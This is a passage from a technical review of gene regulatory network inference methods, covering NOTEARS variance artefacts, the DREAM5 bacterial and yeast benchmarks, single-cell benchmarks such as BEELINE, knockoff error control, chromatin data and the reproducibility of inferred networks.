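Reisach and colleagues built a deliberately naive method that sorts variables by variance and then regresses each one on those before it. It matched NOTEARS on raw simulated data, but NOTEARS did far worse on standardised data. *Unsuitability of NOTEARS for Causal Graph Discovery* (2021) gives a four-variable example in which standardising the data reverses an arrow. In *Tearing Apart NOTEARS* (2022), Seng, Zečević and colleagues showed that someone who can alter the variances can control which network the method returns.

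Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues describe no standardisation step, and their design makes the clue strong. Every gene's noise has the same variance, so any target of an unregulated gene must vary more than its regulator. Their simulator is also more likely to pick the earliest genes in the causal order as regulators, and those genes rarely have regulators themselves. Their simplified version of GES uses the genes' variances to decide which may regulate which, which makes it very close to the naive method of Reisach and colleagues. The simplified GES's directed score of 0.91 shows how informative the variances are.

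Papers disagree about why NOTEARS fails on standardised data. *Structure Learning with Continuous Optimization* (2023) argues that variance sorting may not be the reason. The method's theory requires roughly equal noise, and standardising can make the noise in one variable up to a million times larger than in another. *Standardizing Structural Causal Models* (2024) treats the two explanations as separate factors that can both contribute. The distinction matters little for the 2026 study, because its data have both equal noise and informative variances.

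Some of the causal methods' advantage survives this criticism. PC uses only correlations and partial correlations, which don't depend on units, and it still beat plain correlation at finding links, by 0.92 to 0.81. It beat GENIE3 by only about 0.03. The criticism does apply to the near-perfect directions from NOTEARS and GES, and perhaps to the remaining gap between NOTEARS and PC.

The criticism also applies to the result for hidden causes. In the study's equations, the hidden factors add to each gene's noise. With 16 of them, the noise variance rises from 1 for every gene to an average of 5.8, with large differences between genes. Adding hidden causes therefore also makes the noise unequal, and the study doesn't show how much of NOTEARS's loss is due to each change. Its explanation for the poor performance of causal methods on real cells is similarly uncertain. Dropout and hidden causes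 may be responsible, as Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues propose, but another possible reason is that the variances in real data don't reveal the causal order.

Repeating the runs on standardised data would help to settle this, and some methods might still work well. *Causal Discovery via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) reports that most methods reverse many edges on standardised linear data, while its own method reverses few. But standardising does not remove every artificial clue. In a chain of four genes where each gene after the first equals the one before it plus noise of variance 1, the variances are 1, 2, 3 and 4. After standardising, the correlations between neighbours are 0.71, 0.82 and 0.87, rising in the causal direction. Reisach and colleagues found that a rule based on this pattern guesses the direction of simulated chains better than chance, although Markov equivalence implies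 that no method could do so for chains in general.

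## Blind tests on bacteria and yeast

Simulations leave out much of what makes the networks of real cells hard to infer. For DREAM5, in 2010, the organisers therefore asked teams to infer the regulatory networks of two bacteria and a yeast from real microarray data, along with one simulated network for comparison. The teams did fairly well on *E. coli* and barely better than chance on yeast. The yeast result is hard to interpret because flaws in the methods, the data or the reference network could each explain it.

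### The contest

The organisers took the real data from a public archive, so each table combines many separate experiments. Marbach and colleagues, who published the results in 2012, give these sizes:

| Network | Genes | Likely transcription factors | Microarrays | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 1,643 | 195 | 805 | 487 |
| *E. coli* | 4,297 | 296 | 805 | 487 |
| Yeast | 5,667 | 183 | 536 | 321 |
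| *Staphylococcus aureus* | 2,677 | 90 | 160 | 53 |

To stop teams from looking up published links, the organisers replaced the gene names with codes and did not reveal the organisms. They gave teams a list of likely transcription factors and notes on each sample, such as which gene had been deleted. Twenty-nine teams entered, and the organisers also ran six widely used programs, for a total of 35 methods.

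Few samples came from cells with a deleted or overexpressed transcription factor. The *E. coli* table had 67 such samples, the yeast table had three, and the table for *S. aureus*, a bacterium that infects humans, had none.

The reference networks also differed. For *E. coli*, the organisers used the 2,066 well-supported links from RegulonDB. For yeast, they counted a pair as true if a genome-wide ChIP experiment had found the factor near the gene and the binding motif was also conserved in related species. Unlike RegulonDB, this yeast reference required only evidence of binding. The simulated network copied the *E. coli* wiring from RegulonDB, with 10% random edges added. For *S. aureus*, too few links were available to score predictions.

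GENIE3, the random forest method, had the best overall score. *Fast and accurate inference of gene regulatory networks* (Passemiers, Moreau and Raimondi, 2022) reports GENIE3's AUPR on the same data as 0.288 for the simulated network, 0.096 for *E. coli* and 0.021 for yeast. A random ranking would score roughly 0.01 on the simulated and *E. coli* networks and slightly under 0.02 on yeast. GENIE3's AUROC falls in the same order, from 0.81 to 0.62 to 0.52.

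### Why no type of method won everywhere

GENIE3 and a method based on analysis of variance led the overall ranking but did best only on the *E. coli* network. Two regression methods, one of them TIGRESS, did best on the simulated network. Two "meta" methods, which combine several kinds of calculation, did best on yeast. CLR and ARACNE, both already in wide use, did clearly worse than several teams' methods.

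The type of method a team used was a poor predictor of its score. The regression methods ranged from third best to fourth worst overall, although several used the same lasso. Marbach and colleagues attribute much of the difference to resampling. The best regression methods, unlike the worst, repeated their selection on altered versions of the data, as TIGRESS does. Bayesian networks did worse than average, probably because searching for a good graph takes so long that few teams could repeat the search.

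The type of method did affect which edges a team predicted. Marbach and colleagues compared the ranked lists and found that methods of the same type tended to produce similar lists even when their accuracy differed. Correlation and mutual-information methods did better on feed-forward loops, as described earlier, and also where several regulators share a target or one regulator has several targets, but they predicted more false shortcuts in cascades.

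In the earlier three-gene example, a method that readily removes the A–C link will get the chain right and the loop wrong, and a method that tends to keep the link will do the opposite. With few samples and noisy readings, no setting reliably gets both right. Networks contain these patterns in different proportions, which is probably one reason the best method differed between organisms.

Methods that took account of which transcription factor a knockout experiment had deleted were better at finding that factor's targets and at working out the direction of links between two transcription factors. As in the simulated contests, they also made more cascade errors. Samples without an altered transcription factor, such as those from drug treatments, were less informative but still useful.

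Passemiers and colleagues tested how much knockouts help by removing them from the DREAM5 data, where only about 1% of the genes had been knocked out. They used the contest's overall score, which measures on a logarithmic scale how unlikely each result would be by chance, averaged over the three networks. Their own method, PORTIA, combines a form of partial correlation with knockout effects, and its score fell from 75 to 42. TIGRESS rose slightly, from 32 to 34. GENIE3 fell from 39 to zero, which they take as evidence that it benefits from knockouts even though it isn't given the knockout labels. Such a large drop after losing so few samples is surprising, and I would want to see it repeated before relying on it.

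### Averaging the methods

Marbach and colleagues then combined the methods by averaging each candidate edge's rank across all the teams' lists and sorting the edges by that average. This "community" network would have placed first of 35 on the simulated network, third on *E. coli* and sixth on yeast, and it had by far the best overall score. The yeast rank means little, because nearly all the yeast scores were close to chance. Two individual methods beat the community network on *E. coli*, but nobody could have known in advance which two would do so.

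Averaging works because a false edge that ranks high in one method's list usually does so because of an error specific to that method, while a true edge tends to rank fairly high in most lists. If three methods rank a true edge 100th, 300th and 2,000th, its average rank is 800. A false edge that they rank 50th, 9,000th and 20,000th has an average rank of about 9,700.

The gain depends on how far the methods' errors differ. Suppose each method's score for an edge is the right value plus an error of variance 1, and any two methods' errors correlate at ρ. The average of *K* methods then has an error variance of

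ρ + (1 − ρ)/K

With three methods, the variance falls to 0.47 if ρ = 0.2 but only to 0.87 if ρ = 0.8. At ρ = 0.8, adding more such methods could not bring it below 0.8.

In the contest, combinations of three methods of different types did better than combinations of three similar ones. Combining five randomly chosen methods was enough to beat the typical individual method, and a combination of 20 ranked first or second against its own members 98% of the time. Poor methods did little harm as long as they made up no more than about a fifth of the combination.

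Averaging cannot remove an error that all the methods share, such as a false edge between two genes with a hidden common cause. It also cannot help much if the expression data contain almost no trace of the true edges, as may have happened with yeast.

### Testing new links in the laboratory

Marbach and colleagues cut the *E. coli* community list at 1,688 edges, which connect 1,505 genes, including 204 transcription factors. They chose this cutoff because about half of the predictions they could check against RegulonDB were correct. Even if they could have checked all 1,688 edges and half were correct, the network would contain only 844 of the 2,066 edges in the reference, or 41%, so it misses most of the known links.

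To find out whether the predictions missing from RegulonDB were real, the team picked five transcription factors whose deletion did not feature in the contest data, and tested all 53 of their new predicted targets. Each factor responds to a particular chemical. For example, rhamnose, a sugar, activates RhaR. The team measured each target with and without the chemical, both in normal cells and in cells lacking the factor, and calculated

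(change in normal cells) / (change in cells without the factor)

If the chemical triples a gene's activity in normal cells but raises it by only 20% in cells without the factor, the ratio is 2.5. The team counted a ratio above 2 as strong support and one between 1.8 and 2 as weak support. Of the 53 targets, 20 had strong support and 3 had weak support, for a total of 23 (43%).

Success varied widely among the five factors. Of the 12 predictions for PurR, which regulates nucleotide production, 10 passed, but none passed for RhaR, which regulates the breakdown of rhamnose. Marbach and colleagues point out that nucleotide metabolism changes under many conditions, so the data contained plenty of relevant variation. Cells break down rhamnose only when it is present, and none of the samples tested that condition. CLR's failure on Lrp, described earlier, had a similar cause. But poor sampling can't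 fully explain the differences, because 4 of 7 predictions for the copper-sensing regulator CueR passed even though none of the samples specifically tested copper.

The experiment was a demanding test, but it could not distinguish direct from indirect regulation, because a factor's indirect targets would respond in the same way as its direct ones. Marbach and colleagues acknowledge that showing physical binding would take a ChIP experiment. They also tested six known targets for comparison but describe no tests of randomly chosen genes, so it is unclear how many of those would have passed by chance. With 53 targets, sampling error alone gives a range of about 30% to 57% for the share of targets that pass, and the true uncertainty is larger because the targets belong to only five factors.

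Marbach and colleagues consider the 43% consistent with their estimate of 50% precision. However, the 50% is the share of checkable predictions that were already in RegulonDB, and the 43% applies only to predictions that were not. If 43% of the unlisted half are also real, overall precision would be about 70%. The higher figure is more plausible because by 2024 RegulonDB held almost twice as many well-supported links as the 2012 reference, although changes in how curators grade evidence may explain some of the increase.

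For *S. aureus*, the team also kept 1,688 edges but could not estimate their precision. They compared the network with RegPrecise, a database whose links come largely from computation. Agreement with it is mildly encouraging, but both could be wrong.

### A decade of scores on the same yeast data

Researchers still use the DREAM5 data to test new methods. The table shows the AUPR values that Passemiers and colleagues reported, with AUROC for yeast in the last column.

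| Method | Simulated | *E. coli* | Yeast | Yeast AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GENIE3 (2010) | 0.288 | 0.096 | 0.021 | 0.518 |
| TIGRESS (2012) | 0.307 | 0.067 | 0.020 | 0.514 |
| ENNET (2013) | 0.438 | 0.054 | 0.019 | 0.512 |
| ARACNe-AP (2016) | 0.174 | 0.056 | 0.020 | 0.516 |
| PLSNET (2016) | 0.238 | 0.043 | 0.020 | 0.514 |
| PORTIA (2022) | 0.383 | 0.110 | 0.028 | 0.537 |

PORTIA has the best yeast score of the six, at about one and a half times chance. In a separate comparison, *KBoost* (Iglesias-Martinez, De Kegel and Kolch, 2021) reports a yeast AUPR of 0.02 for all six methods tested, including KBoost and GRNBoost2.

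Progress on the simulated network did not carry over to living cells. ENNET, which builds decision trees in sequence, scored about 50% higher than GENIE3 on the simulated network but little more than half as high on *E. coli*. KBoost showed a similar pattern, scoring 0.43 on the simulated network and 0.04 on *E. coli*, the lowest *E. coli* score in its own comparison. KBoost and ENNET still share first place in that comparison, with overall scores above 300, against 41 for GENIE3. Passemiers and colleagues explain that the simulated network contributes an abnormally large amount to ENNET's overall score because of how the contest's formula estimates very small probabilities. The overall scores alone make these methods look far better at inferring real networks than they are.

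Other yeast data give slightly better results. Passemiers and colleagues tested PORTIA and other methods on three more yeast collections, comparing the results for each with three reference networks. On samples that differed through natural variation, PORTIA had an average AUROC of 0.66 and an AUPR of 0.110, while no other method's AUPR exceeded 0.037. On samples from knockouts and from stressed cells, PORTIA's AUROC was only about 0.55.

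Ma, Kemmeren and colleagues (2014), in *De-Novo Learning of Genome-Scale Regulatory Networks in S. cerevisiae*, ran a broader test, applying 18 variants of association-based methods to 13 yeast datasets. Their main reference was the yeast network of 1,083 links described earlier. They drew a single ROC curve through the best of the 234 resulting networks at each point, which overstates the methods' accuracy because the best networks were chosen after scoring. Even so, the curve's AUROC was only 0.546. Datasets of repeated measurements of unaltered yeast gave 0.499, no better than chance. Datasets covering changes over time or in environment gave 0.521, and those from deliberate perturbations gave 0.541.

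### Why yeast is harder

Marbach and colleagues' main explanation is that the mRNA levels of yeast transcription factors do not track those of their targets. They attribute this to more complex regulation and to control after transcription. If that is right, no method that uses only mRNA can do well. It would also explain why such different methods all scored nearly the same.

But the measured correlation between regulators and their targets depends on which pairs the reference includes. If many of those pairs are not really regulatory, they will show little correlation even if the real pairs correlate well. The yeast reference is based on binding, so the explanation depends on the assumption that a factor regulates the genes it binds near.

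That assumption often fails. Haynes, Maier and colleagues (2013), in *Mapping functional transcription factor networks from gene expression data*, note that the genes a yeast transcription factor binds near typically overlap by only 3% to 5% with the genes that respond to its deletion. They calculated that 97.5% of yeast genes respond to the deletion or overexpression of some transcription factor, but at most 45% respond to one known to bind near them. Their *Supplemental Methods* (2013) list 6,078 links between 152 factors and 2,850 genes, each supported by both binding and response.

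The disagreement could come from faulty binding data. *Ubiquitous Functional Synergy Partially Explains Why Most Transcription Factor Binding Is Non-functional* describes ChIP experiments that produced thousands of apparent binding sites for green fluorescent protein, which should not bind DNA. These false sites tend to fall in open DNA and near highly active genes.

*Low overlap of transcription factor DNA binding and regulatory targets* (2025) makes it unlikely that ChIP is the only problem. Instead of using ChIP, Lakshmi Mahendrawada, Linda Warfield and Steven Hahn mapped 126 yeast transcription factors, nearly the complete set, by attaching to each one an enzyme that cuts the DNA wherever the factor sits, as Fred Hutch's *Rewriting the story about the molecules that turn genes on and off* (2025) explains. Binding near a gene was still a poor predictor of regulation. The team also removed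 many factors rapidly, which leaves less time for indirect effects to build up, and found that many of the genes that responded were far from any detectable binding site.

Requiring both binding and deletion evidence makes a reference stricter, but it may still include indirect targets. Of the 4,034 binding links that Ma and colleagues considered most reliable, 1,083, or 27%, also had support from deletions. Their deletion data contain 991,444 effects, so an average deletion changed the expression of about 12% of genes. If deleting a transcription factor has a typical effect, around 500 of the 4,034 binding links would have gained deletion support by coincidence. Nearly half of the 1,083 links could therefore connect a factor to a gene that it binds near but affects only indirectly.

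All three explanations are probably partly right. A poor reference lowers every method's score, but methods did badly against several references, including ones that used deletions. Control after transcription is well established, but nobody has measured how much of the failure it causes. The DREAM5 yeast table had only three samples with an altered transcription factor. More perturbations did not help much in Ma and colleagues' tests, but the methods they tested did not use information about which gene was altered.

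### Adding binding data

Marbach and colleagues recommend supplementing mRNA measurements with DNA sequence, binding and chromatin data for yeast and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2008), in *Integrating large-scale functional genomic data*, compared yeast networks built from different data and found that the most predictive one combined genetic differences between strains, binding sites and protein interactions.

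Even unreliable prior information can help. Iglesias-Martinez and colleagues took the true links of simulated networks, changed up to half of them at random, and gave KBoost a mild preference for the links on the altered list. KBoost's average AUPR and AUROC were still higher than without the list. Real binding data may help less, because their errors are not random. If false binding sites cluster near highly active genes, they will consistently bias a method towards the same wrong links.

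The gain is also hard to measure fairly. A method that receives binding data will do well against a reference made from binding data, even if neither has much to do with regulation. *A prior-based integrative framework for functional transcriptional regulatory network inference*, by Siahpirani and Roy, notes that networks inferred from expression overlap little with those from either binding or knockouts. A better match to one does not guarantee a better match to the other.

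Haynes and colleagues avoided this problem by checking predictions against binding motifs measured outside the cell. Their method, NetProphet, combines lasso regression with the effects of deleting each factor, and uses no binding data. Its top 4,000 predictions had strong motif support more often than ChIP links did. This was a low standard, because they had set the threshold for strong support so that about 10% of ChIP links would pass, and 6.4% would pass by chance. Still, deleting a regulator appears to be at least as informative for finding its functional targets in yeast as mapping where it binds.

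### A yeast circuit with known wiring

Researchers can avoid doubts about the reference network by building it themselves. In 2009, Cantone and colleagues did this with IRMA, a circuit of five yeast genes that they engineered to regulate one another. They know the circuit's wiring, but it still has the noise and chemistry of a living cell. Galactose switches the circuit on and glucose switches it off.

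Iglesias-Martinez and colleagues tested six methods on IRMA, using 24 measurements for each direction of the switch. When the circuit was switching on, AUROC ranged from 0.56 to 0.74 and AUPR from 0.21 to 0.34. When it was switching off, the ranges were 0.63 to 0.83 and 0.29 to 0.52. PLSNET did best on the switch-on data. KBoost had the best switch-off scores, but its developers had used those same data to choose its settings.

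These AUROC values are much higher than the 0.51 to 0.54 for the whole yeast network, but five genes have only 20 possible links between them, so chance strongly affects the scores. A random ranking would typically score about 0.14 above or below 0.5. The best switch-on result is therefore not clearly better than chance, while the three switch-off results above 0.8 probably are. Yeast mRNA can evidently reveal some regulatory links when a strong signal drives a small circuit. That is far easier than finding a few thousand links among hundreds of thousands of candidates, so the IRMA results cannot show how much of the DREAM5 failure was due to the reference.

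### Modules and highly connected regulators

Some features of an inferred network are more reliable than its individual edges. Marbach and colleagues found that both bacterial community networks divide into modules, groups of genes with many links among themselves, and that most modules correspond to a specific function, such as making flagella or responding to DNA damage. One *S. aureus* module of 27 genes contains several toxin genes and a gene involved in forming biofilms. The other 20 genes had no known function, but their membership in the module suggests that they may also play a part in disease.

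Modules can be correct even when many edges are wrong, because they depend only on which genes belong together. If a method reverses an arrow or adds a shortcut between two genes in the same module, the module stays the same. But a module does not show which of its genes controls the others, and simple co-expression would often be enough to find it.

The methods can also be tested on how many genes they predict each factor regulates. In *ComHub*, Åkesson, Lubovac-Pilav and colleagues (2021) averaged this predicted number across the 35 DREAM5 methods and compared it with the reference. The correlation was 0.71 for the simulated network and 0.38 for *E. coli*, which accounts for only about 14% of the variation between *E. coli* factors. They report no result for yeast. Some of the mismatch may come from the reference, since biologists have studied some *E. coli* factors much more thoroughly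 than others and so know more of their targets.

In yeast, Ma and colleagues found that methods tended to do better on transcription factors with many links in the inferred network. Researchers can count those links without a reference network, which gives them some indication of which parts of the inferred network to trust. Their best example is GCN4, for which one method found half of the direct targets with a precision of 24%, compared with about 2% for most of the full networks. Even at that precision, about three in four predicted targets would fail a laboratory test.

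## Tests on single-cell data and the stability of their results

The largest tables in DREAM5 had 805 samples, whereas a single-cell experiment can yield tens of thousands of cells, each of which counts as a sample. It also measures cells in different states separately instead of averaging them. Yet network inference did not improve sharply once biologists could sequence cells one at a time, which suggests that a shortage of samples was not the main obstacle. Chen and Mar (2018), in *Evaluating methods of inferring gene regulatory networks highlights their lack of performance*, compared five general methods with three designed for single cells, and both groups did poorly. Larger tests since then have mostly given similar results, and Maizels and Briscoe describe the overall result as "widespread poor performance".

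### BEELINE

Most later tests build on BEELINE, a framework that researchers at Virginia Tech published in 2020. They ran 12 algorithms, including GENIE3, GRNBoost2, PPCOR (which computes partial correlations) and PIDC (which scores each pair of genes by how much of their mutual information no third gene duplicates). Eight of the 12 also need the cells ordered by pseudotime, an estimate of how far each cell has moved along a path of development. A separate program makes this estimate by comparing the cells' expression profiles, and it substitutes for the time series that sequencing can't provide.

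The team used three kinds of test. The first used six small invented networks, whose simulated cells moved along simple paths, such as a line, a cycle or a path that splits in three. The second used four published models of development, covering the cortex, spinal cord, blood and gonads, which had more complicated wiring. For both kinds, the team converted on/off rules into differential equations with random noise. They had first tried GeneNetWeaver, the DREAM simulator, on the invented networks, but the simulated cells formed no recognisable path. The third kind of test used five real datasets from human and mouse cells.

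Because the networks differ in density, the team divided each AUPR by the score of a random ranking, so a score of 1 equals chance. Ten of the 12 algorithms scored above 2 on the linear network, and seven scored above 5 on a longer linear network. None reached 2 on the network whose path splits in three. The developmental models were harder. The best score was 1.4 on the gonad model and above 2.5 on the spinal cord model, and only four algorithms beat chance on the cortex model.

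The three algorithms that did best on the invented networks (SINCERITIES, SCRIBE and SINGE) all look for changes in a regulator that come before changes in its target. The team gave them the true simulated times for those networks but only estimated pseudotimes for the developmental models, where their scores fell close to chance. The developmental models also had different wiring, so this comparison alone doesn't show that pseudotime caused the drop. But when the team shuffled the times on some of the invented networks, these three algorithms' scores fell the most. PIDC, GENIE3 and GRNBoost2, which ignore time, did best on both the developmental models and the real cells.

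For the real cells, the team took as many top-ranked edges as the reference contained and scored them by dividing their precision by the precision expected from chance. When the reference was ChIP data from the same cell type, most scores were close to 1 and none exceeded 1.5.

Some of those scores look worse than they are because some of the references were extremely dense. The share of candidate pairs treated as true edges ranged from 8% to 58%. At 58%, a random list has a precision of 58%, so even a perfect list would score only 1.7. At 8%, a perfect list would score 12.5, so density doesn't explain the low scores on the sparser references. The densest reference is also doubtful as a map of regulation. It implies that the average transcription factor regulates more than half of the genes, but factors in yeast often bind near genes that they don't affect.

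In the developmental models, a very large share of the false edges joined genes that were two steps apart in the true network. Results on real cells gave indirect evidence of the same error. Most methods scored higher against STRING, a database of protein associations, than against ChIP data of similar density that was not specific to the cell type. STRING includes indirect associations, so a method that confuses direct with indirect regulation would do relatively well on it.

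### What more cells add

In BEELINE's tests on synthetic networks, varying the number of cells between 100 and 5,000 had no significant effect on five of the 12 algorithms, including GENIE3. The other seven did significantly worse with 100 cells than with 5,000, but only four did significantly worse with 500.

In *Identifying strengths and weaknesses of methods for computational network inference*, McCalla, Fotuhi Siahpirani and colleagues (2023) looked at the same question in real data. They started with 11 single-cell methods and two bulk ones, and dropped three that took too long to run. Their seven datasets from yeast, mice and humans ranged from 163 to 36,199 cells, and dataset size was a poor predictor of how well the methods performed. Cutting the largest dataset to 3,324 cells barely changed the results, but they got worse when a yeast dataset was cut from 17,396 cells to 163.

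That pattern roughly matches sampling theory. The standard error of a correlation near zero is about 1/√n, which is 0.08 for 163 cells, 0.017 for 3,324 and 0.005 for 36,199. With a few thousand cells, chance variation is small compared with the errors that more cells can't fix, such as those from hidden common causes.

The quality of each cell's profile mattered more than the number of cells. The yeast dataset that originally had only 163 cells gave better results than the larger one cut down to 163, and it had more detected genes per cell. McCalla and colleagues conclude that the number of detected genes per cell predicts performance better than the number of cells or the total number of mRNA molecules counted in each cell.

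The team tried filling in the zeros with MAGIC, a program that replaces each cell's readings with averages over similar cells. For most methods and datasets, the inferred networks stayed the same or got worse, though some methods improved on the smallest datasets. This fits the earlier theoretical result that the true expression levels can't be recovered in general. Averaging similar cells may also make genes look related merely because they are active in the same kind of cell.

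McCalla and colleagues ranked the methods across all their datasets and references, and plain correlation, which BEELINE had left out, was among the best by every measure. This surprised them, and they suggest that flaws in the references may be responsible. That is plausible, because a method that leaves in indirect links scores better against a reference that also contains them. But correlation's high ranking also means that these tests provide little evidence that the more elaborate methods work as their designers intended.

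The methods perform better when judged one transcription factor at a time. McCalla and colleagues called a factor "predictable" if its predicted targets overlapped with its reference targets significantly more than expected by chance. The inferred networks had several predictable factors, while random networks almost never had any. These factors were often relevant to the cells being studied, such as SOX2 and NANOG in stem cells and GCN4 in stressed yeast.

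A factor can pass this test even if most of its predicted targets are wrong. Suppose a factor regulates 500 of 5,000 genes and a method predicts 100 targets. About 10 would be correct by chance. If 20 are correct, the P-value is about 0.002, even though 80 predictions are false. The test is therefore better at identifying which regulators matter in a dataset than at showing what they regulate. The team assembled a small stem-cell network from the literature, with 199 links they could check. The top 5,000 edges from PIDC contained 9 of these links, and the top 5,000 from Scribe contained 14.

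### Keeping false links to a stated rate

A biologist could use an incomplete network if its error rate were reliably known. The false discovery rate is the expected share of accepted edges that are false. A method that controlled this rate at 10% would return few edges when the data were poor, but on average nine out of ten of them would be correct.

*Transcriptome data are insufficient to control false discoveries in regulatory network inference* (2024) tests model-X knockoffs, one of the more careful methods for controlling false discoveries. A program creates an artificial copy of each regulator, called a knockoff, without using data on the target gene. The knockoffs have the same statistical relationships with one another and with the other regulators as the originals do. The program then scores each regulator and its knockoff as predictors of the target gene, and the difference between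 the two scores is *W*.

If a regulator tells us nothing about the target beyond what the other regulators do, its copy is just as likely to win as it is, so *W* is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of large negative values therefore shows roughly how many of the large positive ones are due to chance. For a cutoff *t*, the estimated false discovery rate is

(1 + number of edges with W ≤ −t) / (number of edges with W ≥ t)

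If 200 edges score above *t* and 19 score below −*t*, the estimate is (19 + 1)/200, or 10%. Unlike the shuffling test described earlier, this procedure accounts for indirect links, because each copy preserves the regulator's correlations with other regulators. It also accounts for nonlinear responses.

When the researchers compared the accepted edges with ChIP data and other references, the share of false edges was higher than the procedure's estimate, even after they adjusted for edges missing from the references. They conclude that unmeasured common causes are a major source of false edges.

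The earlier example of two genes with a correlation of 0.8 shows how this can happen. Suppose that a hidden factor drives both X and Y, and X is the only measured regulator. A good knockoff of X is unrelated to Y, so X predicts Y much better than the knockoff does, and the procedure accepts an edge from X to Y. The statistics are correct, because X does help predict Y, but it is a mistake to interpret the edge as regulation. Measuring more cells would only make the procedure more likely to accept the edge.

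ChIP is an imperfect reference, however, because many yeast genes that respond to the loss of a factor have no detectable binding site nearby. Adjusting for gaps in a reference may not fully correct for such genes, so some of the excess could come from the references rather than from hidden causes. Either way, users can't assume that the reported error rate is accurate.

### Adding chromatin data

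Badia i Mompel (2025), in *Understanding gene regulation through the analysis of omics data*, says that single-cell measurements of both mRNA and open DNA have led to many new methods, which in principle can infer networks at better resolution. Most of these methods use motifs in open DNA to list each gene's possible regulators, then use expression data to choose among them.

McCalla and colleagues tested a version of this idea by giving three methods a list of likely links based on motifs. For the mouse and human cells, they required the motif to lie in DNA that appeared to be open and occupied. They used the list in two ways. One was simply to favour the listed links. The other was to estimate how active each transcription factor was from the expression of its listed targets, by choosing the activities *P* that minimise

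‖E − A × P‖²

where *E* is the table of expression levels and *A* holds the listed links. This addresses the problem that a factor's mRNA may not reflect its activity. In the lac example, if the three lactose genes switch on together, the calculation would infer that the repressor has become less active. Of course, this only works if the list already includes the right targets.

Adding the list raised the AUPR of a method called MERLIN in 17 of 18 comparisons, but improved its accuracy on the top 5,000 edges in only eight. For another method, Inferelator, using both the list and the estimated activities improved accuracy on the top edges in 15 of 18 comparisons.

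The problem described earlier, of scoring binding evidence against binding references, applies here too, but it can't explain all of MERLIN's gain in AUPR. Six of the 18 comparisons used references based on the effects of altering a regulator. MERLIN had only one loss overall, so it must have improved in at least five of these six.

Methods designed for paired chromatin and expression data are harder to compare. *Gene regulatory network inference with popInfer* compares popInfer with SCENIC+, CellOracle, Dictys, FigR and MIRA, and points out that each method filters genes and binding sites differently. The resulting networks cover different genes and regulators, so their precision-recall scores would not be comparable. The developers instead looked at 104 genes whose activity changes as blood stem cells mature, trimmed the networks to similar sizes, and checked general features and known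 links. They report that popInfer did best on this test, which they chose themselves.

GRETA is a broader and more independent attempt. According to its software guide, gretapy's *Evaluating multimodal GRNs*, it covers 20 methods, 12 datasets and 25 tasks, and filters each reference to links relevant to the tissue. GRETA also breaks each method into steps so its developers can replace one step without changing the others. The networks did well on prediction tasks and recovered some known links, but captured the effects of perturbations poorly.

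They also changed substantially when the developers swapped one step for another, or used chromatin and expression data from different cells instead of the same ones. Even changing the random seed, the arbitrary number that starts a program's random choices, made a large difference, so an edge that depends on the seed is not evidence about the cell. Chromatin data can narrow the list of candidates, but they also add steps where the analyst's choices affect the result. The review *Modeling dynamics, cell type-specificity and perturbations in Gene Regulatory Networks* (2026) still describes fully characterising networks across cell types and states as a significant challenge.

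### Networks read from foundation models

Another source of networks is the inside of foundation models such as scGPT and Geneformer, transformers that treat a cell's genes somewhat as a language model treats words. During training, they learn to fill in information about some genes from the rest. As they do so, they compute attention weights, which determine how much each gene's internal representation draws on every other gene's:

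a(i,j) = exp(s(i,j)) / Σₖ exp(s(i,k))

Here *s(i,j)* is a learned score for how relevant gene *j* is to gene *i*. To extract a network, researchers average the weights *a(i,j)* over many cells and treat a large average as evidence that gene *j* regulates gene *i*.

There are reasons for caution even before looking at any scores. The training task rewards prediction, whether or not the predictor regulates the target. In the earlier chain, A and C predicted B equally well, although only A regulates it. The weights for each gene also add up to 1, so, as with TIGRESS's scores, a gene with no detectable regulator gets the same total as a gene with several. Finally, training on millions of ordinary cells does not remove hidden common causes.

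*Quantifying Ranking Instability Across Evaluation Protocol Axes in Gene Regulatory Network Benchmarking* (Kendiukhov, 2026) examines how stable the ranking of methods is when scGPT's attention weights are compared with GENIE3, GRNBoost2, SCENIC and random baselines. SCENIC starts from a tree-based network like those GENIE3 and GRNBoost2 infer, and keeps the links with motif support. The study pools its results across all the methods, so it doesn't establish whether attention weights recover regulation better than the older methods do.

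Other researchers combine foundation models with other methods. *Network methods for diagonal integration of unpaired single-cell multiomics data* (Barylli, Saha and colleagues, 2026) describes scRegNet, which combines gene representations from a model such as scBERT or scFoundation with a neural network that works on graphs of known regulation. As with GRNFormer, a good score may reflect the known links the system started with. To tell whether the foundation model contributes, one would have to test the system with and without it.

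### One method on two datasets

If references are unreliable, researchers can instead test whether a method gives consistent results across datasets. Kang, Thieffry and Cantini (2021), in *Evaluating the Reproducibility of Single-Cell Gene Regulatory Network Inference Algorithms*, applied each method to two independent datasets from the same tissue or cell type. They kept between 6,212 and 11,242 genes, far more than BEELINE did, and compared the top 100,000 links from each dataset. PIDC did not scale to that many genes, which left GENIE3, GRNBoost2, PPCOR, CLR and GeneNet, which, like PPCOR, is based on partial correlation.

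The table shows how many links GENIE3's two networks had in common. The last column shows the share of GRNBoost2's links that also appeared in a published regulatory map for a similar tissue. GRNBoost2 generally agreed best with the references.

| Cells | Number of cells | GENIE3 links in common | GRNBoost2 links in the published map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | 20,091 and 20,009 | 45.9% | 4.2% |
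| T cells from bowel cancer | 10,805 and 35 | 3% | 14.6% |
| Five types of blood cell | Drawn from 101,935 and 12,046 | 26–56% | About 4–7.6% |

An overlap of 45.9% is much higher than chance. Kang and colleagues don't give the number of transcription factors, but if 500 of the 6,212 retina genes encoded them, there would be 3.1 million candidate pairs, and two random lists of 100,000 would share about 3%. The T-cell result is probably not much better than chance, which is unsurprising because one dataset had only 35 cells. PPCOR failed on that dataset, where genes far outnumbered cells, and produced partial correlations outside the mathematically possible range of −1 to 1.

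The team also split the larger retina dataset into parts to separate the effect of cell numbers from differences between laboratories. Overlap fell for every method as the parts shrank from 10,000 cells to 100, but GENIE3 had the highest overlap at every size. When only the top 1,000 or 100 links were compared, however, CLR and GRNBoost2 were usually more consistent than GENIE3.

Networks inferred from different datasets can agree with each other without agreeing with outside evidence. GRNBoost2's retina networks shared 41.1% of their links, but only 4.2% of the links matched the published map, and 1% had support from motifs. Its T-cell networks shared only 3.4% of their links, but 14.6% matched the map for that tissue. The percentages aren't strictly comparable between tissues because the maps differ.

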